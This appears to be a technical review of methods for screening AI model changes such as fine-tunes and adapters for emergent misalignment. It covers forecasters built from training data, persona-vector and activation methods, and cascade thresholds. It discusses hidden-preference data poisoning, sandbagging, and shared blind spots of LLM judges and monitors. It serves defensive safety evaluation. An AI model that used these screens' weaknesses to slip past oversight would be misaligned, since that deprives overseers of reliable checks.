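| Three frontier models, shown results from weaker models trained on the same data | 0.72 to 0.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the four signals | 0.785 |
| The four signals in the logistic formula | 0.801 |

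The formula's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of harmful cases it caught and the share of harmless cases it cleared, was 69.7 percent. Guessing would score 50 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, two of the frontier models that Chen and colleagues asked directly, scored 48.8 and 51.0 percent. Screens with the same balanced accuracy can have different miss rates. One that caught 70 percent of the harmful cases and cleared 70 percent of the others, and one that caught 50 percent and cleared 90, would both score 70 percent. At an AUROC of 0.80, a team that wanted few misses would still have to evaluate a large share of its fine-tunes.

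The base rate alone, which uses no information about the dataset, beat every frontier model asked directly for a prediction. The test mixes common failure modes with rare ones, so a forecaster can do fairly well just by knowing which are common. But the base rate can't help a team find which of its 20 datasets is most likely to make a model sycophantic, because the base rate for sycophancy is the same for all 20. Within a single failure mode, the base rate's AUROC is exactly 0.5. Adding the model's prior tendency raises it to 0.70, and also adding the two signals from reading the data raises it to 0.79.

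However, when a team has already chosen a dataset and wants to know which misbehaviours to test for, reading the data adds nothing to the base rate and the model's prior tendency, which reach 0.84 within a single dataset. A cascade could therefore use the content signals to decide which fine-tunes to evaluate and past base rates to decide which tests to run first.

The formula is little help in choosing which model to train. Only b depends on the model, and its weight is small, so two models trained on the same data get similar forecasts. Yet Costa and Vicente found that GPT-4.1 lost twice as many points as GPT-4o after fine-tuning on the same insecure code. Chen and colleagues describe their forecaster as mostly measuring how hazardous a dataset is.

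The AUROC is also less certain than its standard error of about 0.03 suggests. That error was calculated as if the 426 questions were independent, but they come from only nine datasets, six of which are versions of UltraChat. When the researchers repeated the analysis with 200 random choices of test models and datasets, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90. A team with a few new datasets should expect an AUROC in that range if its data resemble the benchmark's. The benchmark's datasets each had about 1,000 examples, and a careful reader could find their flaws. None resembled the number sequences, in which a reader could apparently find nothing wrong.

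### Multiple-choice answers and audits

A more basic problem is that the reference labels record which of four ready-made answers a model picks, while a full evaluation measures what it does in conversation. The labels also count very small changes. In 15 percent of the cases labelled yes (leaving out those from harmless datasets), the model picked the misaligned option less than one percentage point more often than before. This happens because the second check compares each model with its own drift after harmless training, and some models hardly drift. Removing these cases kept the AUROC between 0.79 and 0.83, so the main result doesn't depend on them. But a team that defined harm by a fixed margin, such as five percentage points, would get different labels.

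Chen and colleagues also used the forecaster to clean data, which gave them a chance to compare the two kinds of measurement. They took 1,000 UltraChat conversations that had passed OpenAI's filter for fine-tuning data and used a classifier to delete the 244 that showed a misbehaviour the forecaster had predicted. On the multiple-choice questions, models trained on the cleaned data were less misaligned than models trained on all 1,000 conversations, though for some models the difference was tiny.

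The researchers then audited fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 with Petri, a tool from Anthropic in which one model converses with the model under test. A judge then rates how concerning the tested model's behaviour was, from 1 to 10. They ran 1,500 audits of up to 30 turns for each version. The model without fine-tuning averaged 2.82, the model fine-tuned on all the data 2.95, and the model fine-tuned on the cleaned data 2.91. The 0.04 difference between the two fine-tuned models is indistinguishable from zero. In shorter audits of up to 10 turns, the model fine-tuned on the cleaned data again did no better than the one fine-tuned on all the data.

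This result doesn't show that the multiple-choice labels are wrong, because there was so little for the audit to detect. Training GPT-4.1 on all the data raised the rate of misaligned choices by an average of 1.28 percentage points. Cleaning the data reduced that increase to 1.17 points, while deleting 244 examples at random reduced it to 0.73. An audit would need to be extremely sensitive to confirm an improvement of a tenth of a point. A better check would be to audit models trained on many different datasets, including some with large effects, and see whether the forecasts rank them correctly. Chen and colleagues suggest using audits as labels in future work. For now, the AUROC of 0.80 measures only how well the forecasts match a multiple-choice test, and their fidelity to a full behavioural evaluation is unknown and probably lower.

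The cleaning experiments also show that reading the data can miss most examples of a flaw. In a mixture with known flaws, a classifier found only 2 percent of the examples of *sandbagging* (deliberately giving worse answers than the model could) without the forecaster's signals, and 21 percent with them.

Teams that want better labels could use EMERGE, a benchmark from Domingues and colleagues. It measures eight behaviours separately, using 3,202 test items and two judges, and compares each fine-tuned model with its original and usually with a control trained on the same prompts with good answers. In tests of eight models and 13 datasets, models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in quite different ways, so a forecaster trained only on the overall rate could not predict which harm would occur. EMERGE leaves out test items from the field of the training data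 to isolate emergent effects. A team deciding whether to release a model would have to include them, because a medical model that gives bad medical advice is harmful even if it behaves perfectly elsewhere.

### Forecasts from activations

Chen and colleagues' forecaster reads the data as text. Other methods run the data through the unmodified model and examine its activations, which may reveal things that reading the text would miss.

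*Persona Vectors* (2025) introduced one such method. A persona vector is a direction in the activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as being evil or sycophantic. To score a training example, a team runs the model on the example's prompt twice, once followed by the training answer and once followed by the answer that the model would have given anyway. With v for the persona vector and a for the average activation over an answer, the score is

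v · (a(training answer) − a(model's own answer))

The subtraction matters because training on an answer the model would already give changes it little, however bad the answer is. A faster version leaves out the subtraction, so the model doesn't have to generate its own answers.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, tested both versions and compared them with a more thorough method of their own. Theirs estimates how each training example changes the weights, and how that change in turn affects the trait:

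influence = cᵀ H⁻¹ g

Here g is the direction of weight change that makes the training answer more likely, and c is the direction that most increases activity along the persona vector. The matrix H describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction, and so how hard it is to move the weights that way. Kowal and colleagues show that replacing H, and one other matrix implicit in the product, with the identity matrix gives roughly the persona-vector score.

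The researchers mixed good examples with bad ones, such as harmful medical advice or mathematics solutions with mistakes, then used each method to pick out the worst examples and retrained the model without them. For 1,000 examples, the fast projection took 57 seconds, the full projection 142 seconds and concept influence 1,170 seconds, not counting the time spent computing H. The projections worked well when the bad data were closely related to the trait, as harmful medical advice is to evil. On the mathematics mistakes, the fast version sometimes failed entirely and the full version became less reliable. This is a serious limitation because teams most need help finding flawed data that have no visible connection to the harm. Influence methods were more reliable, but they normally start from the trained model, so they are more useful for explaining a bad fine-tune than for avoiding one.

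These experiments rank examples within a dataset, but a team deciding which fine-tunes to test has to rank whole datasets. *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the effect of fine-tuning on a whole dataset. Its method runs the unmodified model on the training examples, averages the last-token activations across them, and adds that average to the model's activations as a steering vector while the model answers test questions. The results below are for Qwen3-14B. The first four rows give the percentage of answers that named a particular favourite, after training on data that people and language models had screened for any mention of it. The last four give the percentage of unsafe answers.

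| Training data | Before | After fine-tuning | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden preference for pandas | 13.4 | 30.0 | 25.8 |
| Hidden preference for the UK | 5.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| Hidden preference for Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 98.4 | 22.0 |
| Hidden preference for New York | 75.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 |
| General instructions, no safety topics | 40.8 | 44.9 | 52.1 |
| General instructions, some safety topics | 40.8 | 41.9 | 47.3 |
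| Secure code | 40.8 | 47.9 | 45.1 |
| Insecure code | 40.8 | 45.4 | 44.9 |

The method detected something in the hidden-preference data, where a keyword search and a reading by GPT-4o both found nothing. But it badly underestimated the effect for Reagan and got the direction wrong for New York. On safety, it correctly predicted a rise in harm for all four datasets, but it ranked both instruction datasets above both code datasets, when the code datasets did more damage. The rank correlation was −0.6. That could easily be chance, since there were only four datasets and the differences were small, but it gives a team no reason to rely on the ranking.

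Wang and colleagues also tried a range of injection strengths and reported the best result, which in the safety tests came from the strength that gave the highest unsafe rate. For the instructions without safety topics, half that strength gave 46.9 percent, much closer to the true rate. A team making a real forecast needs a rule for choosing the strength before it knows the outcome. The method took between a tenth and a quarter of the GPU time of fine-tuning, but the model still has to answer the test questions, so the savings come mainly from skipping the training.

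Activations may be more useful for choosing test questions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that the unmodified model's activations on a question could predict how aligned its answer would be after fine-tuning. A team could use these predictions to include the questions most likely to produce misaligned answers in its short behavioural test.

### A little training

A team that doesn't trust any of these forecasts can start the fine-tune and stop early. The shortest possible run is a single step of the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. Nadaf measured what this step does to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using a collection of prompts that each come with one misaligned and one aligned answer. The *margin*, M, is the average log-probability that the model gives to the misaligned answers minus the average for the aligned ones. With the common optimiser Adam, the first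 step moves every weight by the same amount, up or down, in the direction u = −sign(∇L), where ∇L is the gradient of the training loss. The effect on the margin is then approximately proportional to

R = ∇M · u

A positive R means the first step makes misaligned answers relatively more likely. Nadaf computed R for each of 75 groups of prompts, then trained the model for 375 steps and measured how far each group's margin had moved. The correlation between R and this movement was between 0.77 and 0.80, and the relationship was already present by step 20.

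The first training step mostly predicts which prompts will move, and they move in much the same way whatever the data. Across the prompt groups, R for insecure code and R for the same code in an educational setting had a correlation of 0.99, though the average was about 7 percent higher for insecure code. When Nadaf compared the directions of the steps, ordinary chat data scored higher than either, so a team that ranked datasets by this measure would test the chat data before the insecure code. A judge rated the insecure-code models' answers misaligned 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time and the educational models' answers 4.5 to 8.0 percent, the reverse of the usual order. All these results come from one model, in which emergent misalignment is weak. The first step looks useful for choosing prompts or comparing two versions of the same dataset, but not for ranking unrelated datasets.

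Longer trial runs have a different problem, which is that they may still end before misalignment appears. Betley and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model every 10 steps as it trained on secure or insecure code. The probabilities of misaligned answers changed quickly at first in both cases and diverged only after about 40 steps. Chen and colleagues' recipe for open models, with 1,000 examples seen three times in batches of 32, takes only 94 steps. If the same delay applied there, a trial run would have to cover nearly half the training to detect a difference. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* likewise found that models learn the intended task before they become misaligned, so a model that looks safe at an early checkpoint may become misaligned later. That paper recommends stopping training early, which avoided misalignment in most cases and kept over 90 percent of the task performance.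 Betley and colleagues doubted that this would work, because in their runs the model was still getting better at the task after misalignment had appeared.

A team can also train a smaller model on the same data and test that model. When Chen and colleagues gave three frontier models the results from weaker models trained on the same dataset, the AUROC of their predictions rose from between 0.57 and 0.64 to between 0.72 and 0.76. Most of the gain came from the first weaker model, so a team wouldn't need many. Emergent misalignment tends to be stronger in larger and more capable models, so harm in the small model is a good reason to test the large one, but a clean result is only weak evidence that the large one is safe.

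### Who could use each method

Every one of these methods needs the training data. They differ in how much access to the model they need.

| Method | What it needs besides the data | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Four-signal forecaster | The original model's answers to multiple-choice questions, and results from earlier fine-tunes | The model's host, a customer, or an assessor who has the data |
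| Persona-vector projection, or injecting the average activation | The original model's activations | The host, or anyone if the weights are public |
| Concept influence | Gradients, normally from the fine-tuned model | The host, or anyone if the weights are public |
| First optimiser step | The original model's gradients, and pairs of aligned and misaligned answers | The host, or anyone if the weights are public |
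| Short trial run | Training access and early checkpoints | The host, or a customer if the host provides checkpoints |
| Smaller model trained on the same data | An open model, and a test of it after training | Anyone who has the data |

A company that hosts fine-tuning for its customers could run any of these methods before starting the job, because it has both the model's weights and the customer's data. A customer of a closed model can use only the forecaster, a smaller model, and perhaps a short trial run.

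An outside assessor usually has neither the data nor the weights. Chen and colleagues point out that their method would suit a system where developers publish their training data but keep their weights private. The assessor might not need to query the model, because the forecaster's AUROC fell only from 0.797 to 0.782 without b. An assessor who received the adapter without its training data would have to rely on the weight-based scores.

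## Setting thresholds in a sequence of tests

Once a team has scored its interventions for risk, it must decide how high a score calls for a full evaluation. If it runs several tests in a row, it needs a cut-off for each. These cut-offs affect one another, because the stricter the first test is, the fewer interventions reach the second. Researchers who search for drugs by computer face the same problem, and some have worked out how to set all the cut-offs together.

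### The cascade as an optimisation problem

Woo, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Decision Making in High-Throughput Virtual Screening Pipelines*, describe a cascade of N tests for screening molecules. Test i gives each candidate x a score fᵢ(x), costs cᵢ per candidate, and has a threshold λᵢ. Only candidates that reach the threshold go on, so if Xᵢ is the group that takes test i, the next group is

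Xᵢ₊₁ = {x in Xᵢ : fᵢ(x) ≥ λᵢ}

The last threshold, λ_N, defines what counts as a target, so experts set it in advance. The others are free to choose. With |Xᵢ| for the number of candidates that take test i, the whole screen costs

c₁|X₁| + c₂|X₂| + … + c_N|X_N|

To predict how many targets a set of thresholds will find, a team has to know how the scores go together. The *joint score distribution*, p(y₁, …, y_N), gives the probability density of every combination of scores. The share of candidates that pass every test is the integral of p over the region where every score is at or above its threshold:

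r(λ₁, …, λ_N) = ∫ … ∫ p(y₁, …, y_N) dy₁ … dy_N

Woo and colleagues choose the thresholds that maximise r within a cost budget C. They also solve a version with no fixed budget, in which they minimise α times the share of targets missed plus (1 − α) times a standardised cost. A larger α puts more weight on finding targets.

*CascadeFilter* (2026) reverses the first problem by minimising cost for a target accuracy. Its cascade sorts documents with a small language model, first on extracts and then on the full text, and sends the hard cases to a more expensive model. It chooses both thresholds together. A safety team needs a similar method with a target for sensitivity instead of accuracy, because a screen that flags nothing is highly accurate when harm is rare.

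### Optimised thresholds and fixed quotas

Woo and colleagues simulated four tests on 100,000 candidates, 100 of which were targets. The tests used 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units of resources per candidate, so giving every candidate the last test would use 100 million units. The scores followed a normal distribution, with a correlation of either 0.8 or 0.5 between neighbouring tests. The correlation fell by 0.1 for each further step apart, so it was 0.6 or 0.3, respectively, between the first and last tests.

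They compared their thresholds, with α at 0.5, to the simple rule many screening projects use of passing a fixed fraction of candidates at each stage. Costs are percentages of the full 100 million.

| Rule | Found, correlation 0.8 | Cost | Found, correlation 0.5 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised thresholds | 99 | 14% | 96 | 50% |
| Pass the top three-quarters | 100 | 49% | 93 | 49% |
| Pass the top half | 98 | 16% | 69 | 16% |
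| Pass the top quarter | 78 | 2.5% | 28 | 2.5% |

The top-quarter rule did badly partly because it used so few resources. It sent 25,000 candidates to the second test, 6,250 to the third and about 1,560 to the last, regardless of how good the tests were. When a quota used about the same resources as the optimised thresholds, it found nearly as many targets (93 against 96 in the harder case). But a team needs to know how well the tests agree to choose a quota that will work, and with that information it can calculate the optimised thresholds instead.

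A quota fixes the testing effort and lets the number of misses vary. When the tests were weaker, the optimised cascade sent more candidates on, and its testing effort rose from 14 to 50 percent. The top-quarter quota used the same effort as before but missed 50 more targets. Most of this increase comes from the first test. A typical target scores about 3.4 standard deviations above average on the last test. If the first and last tests have a correlation of 0.3, that target will score only about 1.0 above average on the first test, where the cutoff for the top quarter is 0.67. Roughly a third of targets fall below that cutoff and never reach the second test, compared with only about one in 20 when the correlation is 0.6.

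Quotas also fail when targets are common. Woo and colleagues built a cascade from four programs that identify a type of RNA, and ran it on about 105,000 sequences. The slowest program, run alone, accepted 50,266 of them. With optimised thresholds, the cascade found 48,402 with 54 percent as much computation. Passing the top half at each stage found only 12,653, close to the maximum possible, because halving 105,000 three times leaves about 13,000. A safety team that always tested the top quarter of its new adapters would have the same problem in a week when 300 of 1,000 were harmful. Even with a perfect predictor, it would release at least 50 harmful ones.

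The RNA example also shows that adding stages can matter less than having one good stage. A program called CPAT took about a nine-hundredth of the time of the slowest program, and their scores had a correlation of 0.93. A cascade of those two found 47,950 sequences in 51 percent of the full computing time, so the other two programs added very little.

No predictor of harm from a model change is known to be that good. Ong and colleagues' forecast ranked steering vectors by their effect on one behaviour with correlations of 0.27 to 0.37, about the same as the first test in the harder simulation. Using only that first test and the last one, Woo and colleagues found 89 targets and still used 57 percent of the full computation. They knew the joint distribution exactly in the simulation, and estimated it for the RNA cascade from 4 percent of the sequences, or about 4,200 examples, which is more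 fully evaluated interventions than any team is likely to have.

### Misses that reach users

Drug researchers look for rare good candidates and discard the rest, whereas a safety team looks for rare harmful model changes and releases the rest. The same algebra applies if a high score means probable harm, but a miss has different consequences. Finding 78 of 100 promising molecules may be plenty for a chemist, who loses an opportunity with each miss, but a safety team that catches 78 of 100 harmful changes releases the other 22 to its users.

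It therefore makes sense for a safety team to fix the acceptable miss rate first and then work out how much testing the screen will require. If the team can't do that much testing, it can make fewer interventions or hold some back until it has time to test them. Raising the threshold to reduce testing would result in more harmful releases.

The same priority can guide the rules for closing a case. *HydroJEV* (2026) describes a fast screen for cyberattacks and faults in water networks, where the worst mistake is to dismiss a real one as harmless. In one version, operators can close a case only if the screen and a second method give the same harmless explanation. A language model reviews all other cases, including those where the screen failed to run. The equivalent for adapters would be to flag any adapter that has no score, for instance because its file was in an unexpected format.

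### A thousand interventions

Suppose a team has 1,000 interventions, of which 50 are harmful, and one static predictor with an AUROC of 0.80, about what Chen and colleagues' forecaster achieved from training data. Suppose also that the scores of the harmless interventions are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the scores of the harmful ones have the same distribution shifted up by d.

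First, find d. The difference between a random harmful score and a random harmless one has mean d and standard deviation √2. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive, so

AUROC = Φ(d / √2), and d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) uses the same formula to simulate scores with a chosen AUROC. For an AUROC of 0.80, Φ⁻¹(0.80) is 0.842 and d is 1.19.

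To catch 95 percent of the harmful interventions, the team needs a cut-off 1.645 standard deviations below the harmful interventions' mean, at 1.19 − 1.645 = −0.455. The share of harmless interventions above that cut-off is 1 − Φ(−0.455), or 67.5 percent, which is 641.5 of the 950.

Adding the 47.5 harmful interventions above the cut-off gives 689 full evaluations. The team releases the other 311, of which 2.5 are harmful on average. The same steps give the other rows below.

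| AUROC | Sensitivity | Cut-off | Full evaluations | Released | Harmful among those released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 95% | −0.455 | 689 | 311 | 2.5 |
| 0.80 | 80% | 0.349 | 386 | 614 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 95% | 0.681 | 283 | 717 | 2.5 |

With an AUROC of 0.80, the screen saves less than a third of the evaluations if the team requires 95 percent sensitivity, because the last few harmful interventions take the most evaluations to find. The first 386 evaluations find 40 harmful interventions, or about one in ten, while the next 303 find only 7.5, or one in 40. With an AUROC of 0.95, the team could reach the same sensitivity with 283 evaluations instead of 689, so a better predictor would save far more evaluations than a carefully chosen threshold.

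These figures assume a base rate of 5 percent. At the 22 percent base rate in Chen and colleagues' test, the cut-off in the first row would lead to 736 evaluations, and harmful releases would rise from 2.5 to 11.

The normal curves are a bigger assumption, because 95 percent sensitivity depends on the lowest-scoring harmful interventions. Suppose the predictor can't detect five of the 50 harmful interventions, like the number sequences that passed on misalignment, so they score like harmless ones. The cut-off in the first row would then miss about four of the 50, and the one in the last row about six. The better predictor does worse here because its higher cut-off releases more of the interventions that look harmless. The team would notice neither error without auditing the interventions it released.

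A team with a collection of known harmful interventions can set a threshold without assuming any curve. It scores them all and uses the lowest score as the threshold. If there are n of them and the next harmful intervention comes from the same source, each of the n + 1 is equally likely to have the lowest score. The chance of missing that next intervention is therefore at most 1/(n + 1), so 19 known cases are enough for a 5 percent limit. *Small-lesion evidence under budgeted whole-slide acquisition* (2026) used this method on microscope slides that might contain small areas of cancer. It had 11 to 16 known cases at a time, which was enough to set a 10 percent limit.

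The guarantee fails if the new cases differ from the old ones, which is why the slide study checked the miss rate separately in each medical centre. A new kind of adapter could also break the guarantee. In experiments by Paul and by Bao and colleagues, scores learned from one kind of altered adapter ranked another kind in the wrong order.

### The price of a miss

So far the 95 percent has been an arbitrary choice. A team can derive its cut-off instead from what a miss would cost. Let p be the probability that an intervention is harmful given its score, T the cost of a full evaluation, and L the cost of releasing a harmful intervention. Releasing it has an expected cost of pL. Flagging it costs T, assuming that the full evaluation finds the harm and the team then withholds the change. The team should therefore flag the intervention when

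pL > T, or p > T / L

If missing a harmful intervention would be 100 times as bad as running a full evaluation, the team should flag for evaluation any intervention with more than a 1 percent chance of being harmful.

Doctors use almost the same rule. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) show in *Extensions to decision curve analysis* that a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20 percent or more must regard a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, because the odds at 20 percent are one to four. The formula above gives L = 5T at this threshold. The two agree because a patient with cancer needs the biopsy anyway. His loss is T if he has the biopsy and 5T if the cancer is missed, a difference of 4T.

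To apply the rule, the team has to turn a score into a probability. In the example, the odds that an intervention with score x is harmful are

odds = (50 / 950) × e^(dx − d²/2)

The first factor is the odds before seeing the score. The second is the frequency of score x among harmful interventions divided by its frequency among harmless ones. At the cut-off for 95 percent sensitivity, x is −0.455 and the odds are 0.053 × 0.287 = 0.015, so p is 1.5 percent. A team that chooses this cut-off is treating a missed harmful intervention as about as bad as running 67 full evaluations. At the cut-off for 80 percent sensitivity, p is 3.8 percent, and the equivalent number of evaluations is about 26.

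Suppose instead that preventing one miss is worth 1,000 full evaluations, which doesn't seem extreme for a change that goes out to millions of people. The team should then flag anything with more than a 0.1 percent chance of harm. With an AUROC of 0.80, it would flag 997 of the 1,000 interventions, and the screen would be pointless. With an AUROC of 0.95, it would flag 720 and release 280, and on average only one batch in ten would include a harmful release. Weak predictors are therefore useful mainly for changes whose worst effects are modest, such as an adapter that a dozen employees use to summarise meetings. A team can use a different L, and so a different cut-off, for each intervention.

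By the same reasoning, an extra test is worthwhile only if it lowers the expected loss from mistakes by more than the test costs. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) gives an example from diabetes screening in which a missed case is weighted five times as heavily as a false alarm. Adding two more pieces of information about each patient lowered the expected loss by 0.009 but cost 0.01, so it was better to act on the first three measurements. Adding all the remaining information made the decisions slightly worse, even before counting its cost.

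### Dividing the misses between two stages

In a cascade, a harmful intervention gets a full evaluation only if every earlier stage flags it. If two stages each have 95 percent sensitivity and make their mistakes independently, the cascade catches 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 percent, of harmful interventions. The team in the example would release about five harmful changes instead of 2.5. To keep overall sensitivity at 95 percent, the team has to make at least one stage flag more interventions.

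Suppose the team adds a short behavioural test that has an AUROC of 0.95 and uses one-twentieth of the resources of a full evaluation. The static predictor still has an AUROC of 0.80 and uses almost no resources. Each of these designs misses 2.5 harmful interventions on average.

| Design | Short tests | Full evaluations | Total cost, in full evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short test only | 1,000 | 283 | 333 |
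| Both stages at 97.5% sensitivity | 788 | 310 | 349 |
| Static predictor at 99%, short test at 96% | 878 | 280 | 324 |
| Short test on everything, then combine the two scores | 1,000 | 206 | 256 |

Dividing the misses equally between the stages is worse than having no static predictor at all. The equal split saves 212 short tests, but the short test then needs a lower cut-off, which leads to 27 more full evaluations. Giving the weak static predictor a very loose cut-off works better, though it saves only about 3 percent compared with using the short test alone. Woo and colleagues therefore choose all the thresholds together.

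The last design saves the most because it doesn't reduce the static score to a yes or no. An intervention with a borderline result on the short test may need a full evaluation if its static score was high, but not if it was low. The team adds the two scores, weighting each by its d, and the combined score has a separation of √(1.19² + 2.33²) = 2.61, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.97. If the short test required far more resources, it could be better to run it on fewer interventions. The team fixes all these thresholds in advance, whereas multi-fidelity Bayesian optimisation chooses each test based on the results so far.

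### When two tests make the same mistakes

The figure of 206 depends on the two tests making their mistakes independently. Sabroso-Lasa, Esteban and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the role of correlation among markers in prediction models*, give formulas for what happens when they don't. For two equally good predictors with normal scores, the best combination has

AUROC = Φ(d / √(1 + ρ))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two scores, measured separately within the harmful and harmless groups because any two useful predictors will agree to some extent just by both detecting harm. For two predictors that each have an AUROC of 0.80, the formula gives the following results at 95 percent sensitivity.

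| Correlation of errors | Combined AUROC | Full evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 508 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 624 |
| 0.8 | 0.81 | 667 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 689 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second predictor loses almost two-thirds of its benefit. A predictor that is much weaker than the other can lose all of its benefit. If the static score and the short test in the previous example had a correlation of 0.5, combining them would require 283 full evaluations, the same as the short test alone.

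Adding predictors doesn't necessarily help. *Prospects for developing an accurate diagnostic biomarker panel for low prevalence cancers* simulated a blood test for cancer that combined 40 weak markers. The test's sensitivity was at least 99 percent when the markers were independent, but it fell to 94 percent when the average correlation between markers was only 0.05, and to 84 percent when it was 0.15.

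A team might instead flag an intervention if either of two predictors does. With 80 percent sensitivity each and independent mistakes, both would miss a harmful intervention 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of the time, so the team would expect to miss two of the 50. The general formula adds the covariance of the two verdicts among harmful interventions:

chance that both miss = (1 − Se₁)(1 − Se₂) + covariance

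Here Se₁ and Se₂ are the two sensitivities. If the verdicts have a correlation of 0.5, the covariance is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08, and the team misses six harmful interventions instead of two. False alarms fall because the two predictors now agree more often.

*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) gives a small real example. A stool test for bowel cancer detected nine of ten cancers. If its errors were independent, repeating the test and counting a patient as positive if either result was positive should have raised the sensitivity from 90 to 99 percent. It stayed at 90 percent because the second test missed the same patient. Ten cancers are too few for a precise estimate, but repeated misses are plausible, since a tumour that isn't bleeding during one test may not be bleeding during the next.

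In a cascade where both stages must flag an intervention, shared mistakes cause fewer misses than independent ones, because the first stage has already released the interventions that the second would have missed. But the second stage also removes fewer false alarms, so the saving shrinks. Shared mistakes are more dangerous when a team uses one predictor to check the interventions another has released. As *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains, when two tests tend to agree, the second is less sensitive than usual among people whom the first called negative. A team that ran a second static predictor on its 311 released interventions and flagged none of them would have less reason for confidence than that predictor's overall sensitivity suggests.

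Language-model judges share many of their mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested cascades that begin with Jev, an inexpensive classifier, and send its uncertain verdicts to a language model. The judges had to match human grades on essays, chatbot replies and other texts. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if their mistakes had been independent. On seven of nine sets of texts, a cascade matched the best language-model judge for less than half the cost. But even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, no cascade with the standard judges beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points.

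A panel of judges has the same limitation. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges would have, and all nine were wrong on 5.1 percent of the items. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models are individually accurate or come from the same developer.

These studies compare one judge with another. A score computed from weights may well fail on different interventions than a behavioural test does, though no published study appears to have measured this for model changes. But the short behavioural test and the full evaluation often use similar judges, and the full evaluation defines which interventions count as harmful. If both judges accept the same subtly dangerous answers, the team will record the intervention as harmless and the short test as correct.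 More full evaluations with the same judge wouldn't reveal the mistake, so a person needs to read some of the answers.

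## Multi-fidelity Bayesian optimisation and what it needs to work

A cascade with fixed cut-offs tests each candidate without using the results from earlier ones. If the first ten full evaluations show that adapters trained on medical text tend to be harmful, the cascade still treats the eleventh medical adapter like any other. *Bayesian optimisation* uses all the results so far to choose the next test. Chemists and engineers use it to find a good molecule or design in few experiments. The multi-fidelity version also chooses how accurate each experiment should be, and so how many resources it needs.

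### Predictions with error bars

The method needs a forecast for every test that nobody has run yet, and an estimate of how wrong that forecast might be. Both usually come from a *Gaussian process*, which treats all the results, known and unknown, as one joint normal distribution in which similar candidates have correlated results. A function called the *kernel*, κ, sets the covariance between two candidates. A common choice makes it shrink with the distance z between their descriptions:

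κ(x, x′) = s² exp(−z² / 2h²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the results before any testing, and h controls how quickly the similarity fades. The description of an adapter could be the leading directions of its weight change or a summary of its training data.

Suppose a team has tested some candidates and listed, in Y, how far each result was from the average it expected. The forecast for a new candidate x, relative to the same average, is then

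mean μ(x) = kᵀ(K + η²I)⁻¹Y

variance σ²(x) = κ(x, x) − kᵀ(K + η²I)⁻¹k

K holds the covariances among the tested candidates, k holds those between x and each tested candidate, η² is the variance of the measurement noise, and I is the identity matrix.

With a single noise-free result, the forecast is simple to calculate. Suppose the full evaluation measures the change in the rate of harmful answers, and the team expects changes to average 0 percentage points with a standard deviation of 10. It tests one adapter and finds a rise of 30 points. For a similar adapter, whose result has a correlation of 0.8 with the first, the forecast is 0.8 × 30 = 24 points, with a standard deviation of 10 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 6. For a very different adapter, with a correlation of 0.1, the forecast is 3 points with a standard deviation of 9.95, so the team has learned almost nothing about it.

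An *acquisition rule* turns the forecasts into a choice. One popular rule tests the candidate with the highest *upper confidence bound*:

μ(x) + √β σ(x)

The team chooses √β, which sets how much uncertainty counts. If √β is 2, the similar adapter scores 24 + 12 = 36 and the different one about 23, so the team tests the similar one next. Once the team has tested all the adapters close to that one, the uncertainty about them is small, and an unfamiliar adapter can score higher. *Multi-Fidelity Cost-Aware Bayesian Optimization* (Zanjani Foumani, Shishehbor and colleagues, 2022) reviews several alternatives. *Expected improvement* is the average amount by which a result would beat the best so far, and the *knowledge gradient* is based on how the test would change the model's later forecasts.

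### Adding a quicker test

With two tests, the model also has to describe how their results go together. *CAMERA* (2022), a paper on estimating how often engineered systems fail, mentions a widely used approach named after the statisticians Kennedy and O'Hagan, which treats the accurate result as a scaled copy of the rough one plus a correction:

f_high(x) = ρ f_low(x) + δ(x)

The scale factor ρ is a single number, and δ is a separate Gaussian process. If the quick test uses plain harmful requests and the full evaluation adds attacks, for example, ρ could be 2 because attacks double the usual effect, while δ covers harm that appears only under attack. The covariances follow from the formula:

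cov(f_high(x), f_low(x′)) = ρ κ_low(x, x′)

cov(f_high(x), f_high(x′)) = ρ² κ_low(x, x′) + κ_δ(x, x′)

A quick test of one adapter therefore changes the forecast for the full evaluation of every similar adapter.

The simplest rule for choosing between the tests makes a cruder assumption. Kandasamy, Dasarathy and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-fidelity Gaussian Process Bandit Optimisation*, assume that the quick result is never more than a known amount, ζ, away from the accurate one. Their method, MF-GP-UCB, fits a separate Gaussian process to each test. Each process gives an upper limit on the accurate result, and for the quick test the limit is

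μ_low(x) + √β σ_low(x) + ζ

The method takes the lower of the two limits for each candidate and selects the candidate with the highest such value. The team runs the quick test if the uncertainty √β σ_low is still above a threshold γ, and the accurate test otherwise.

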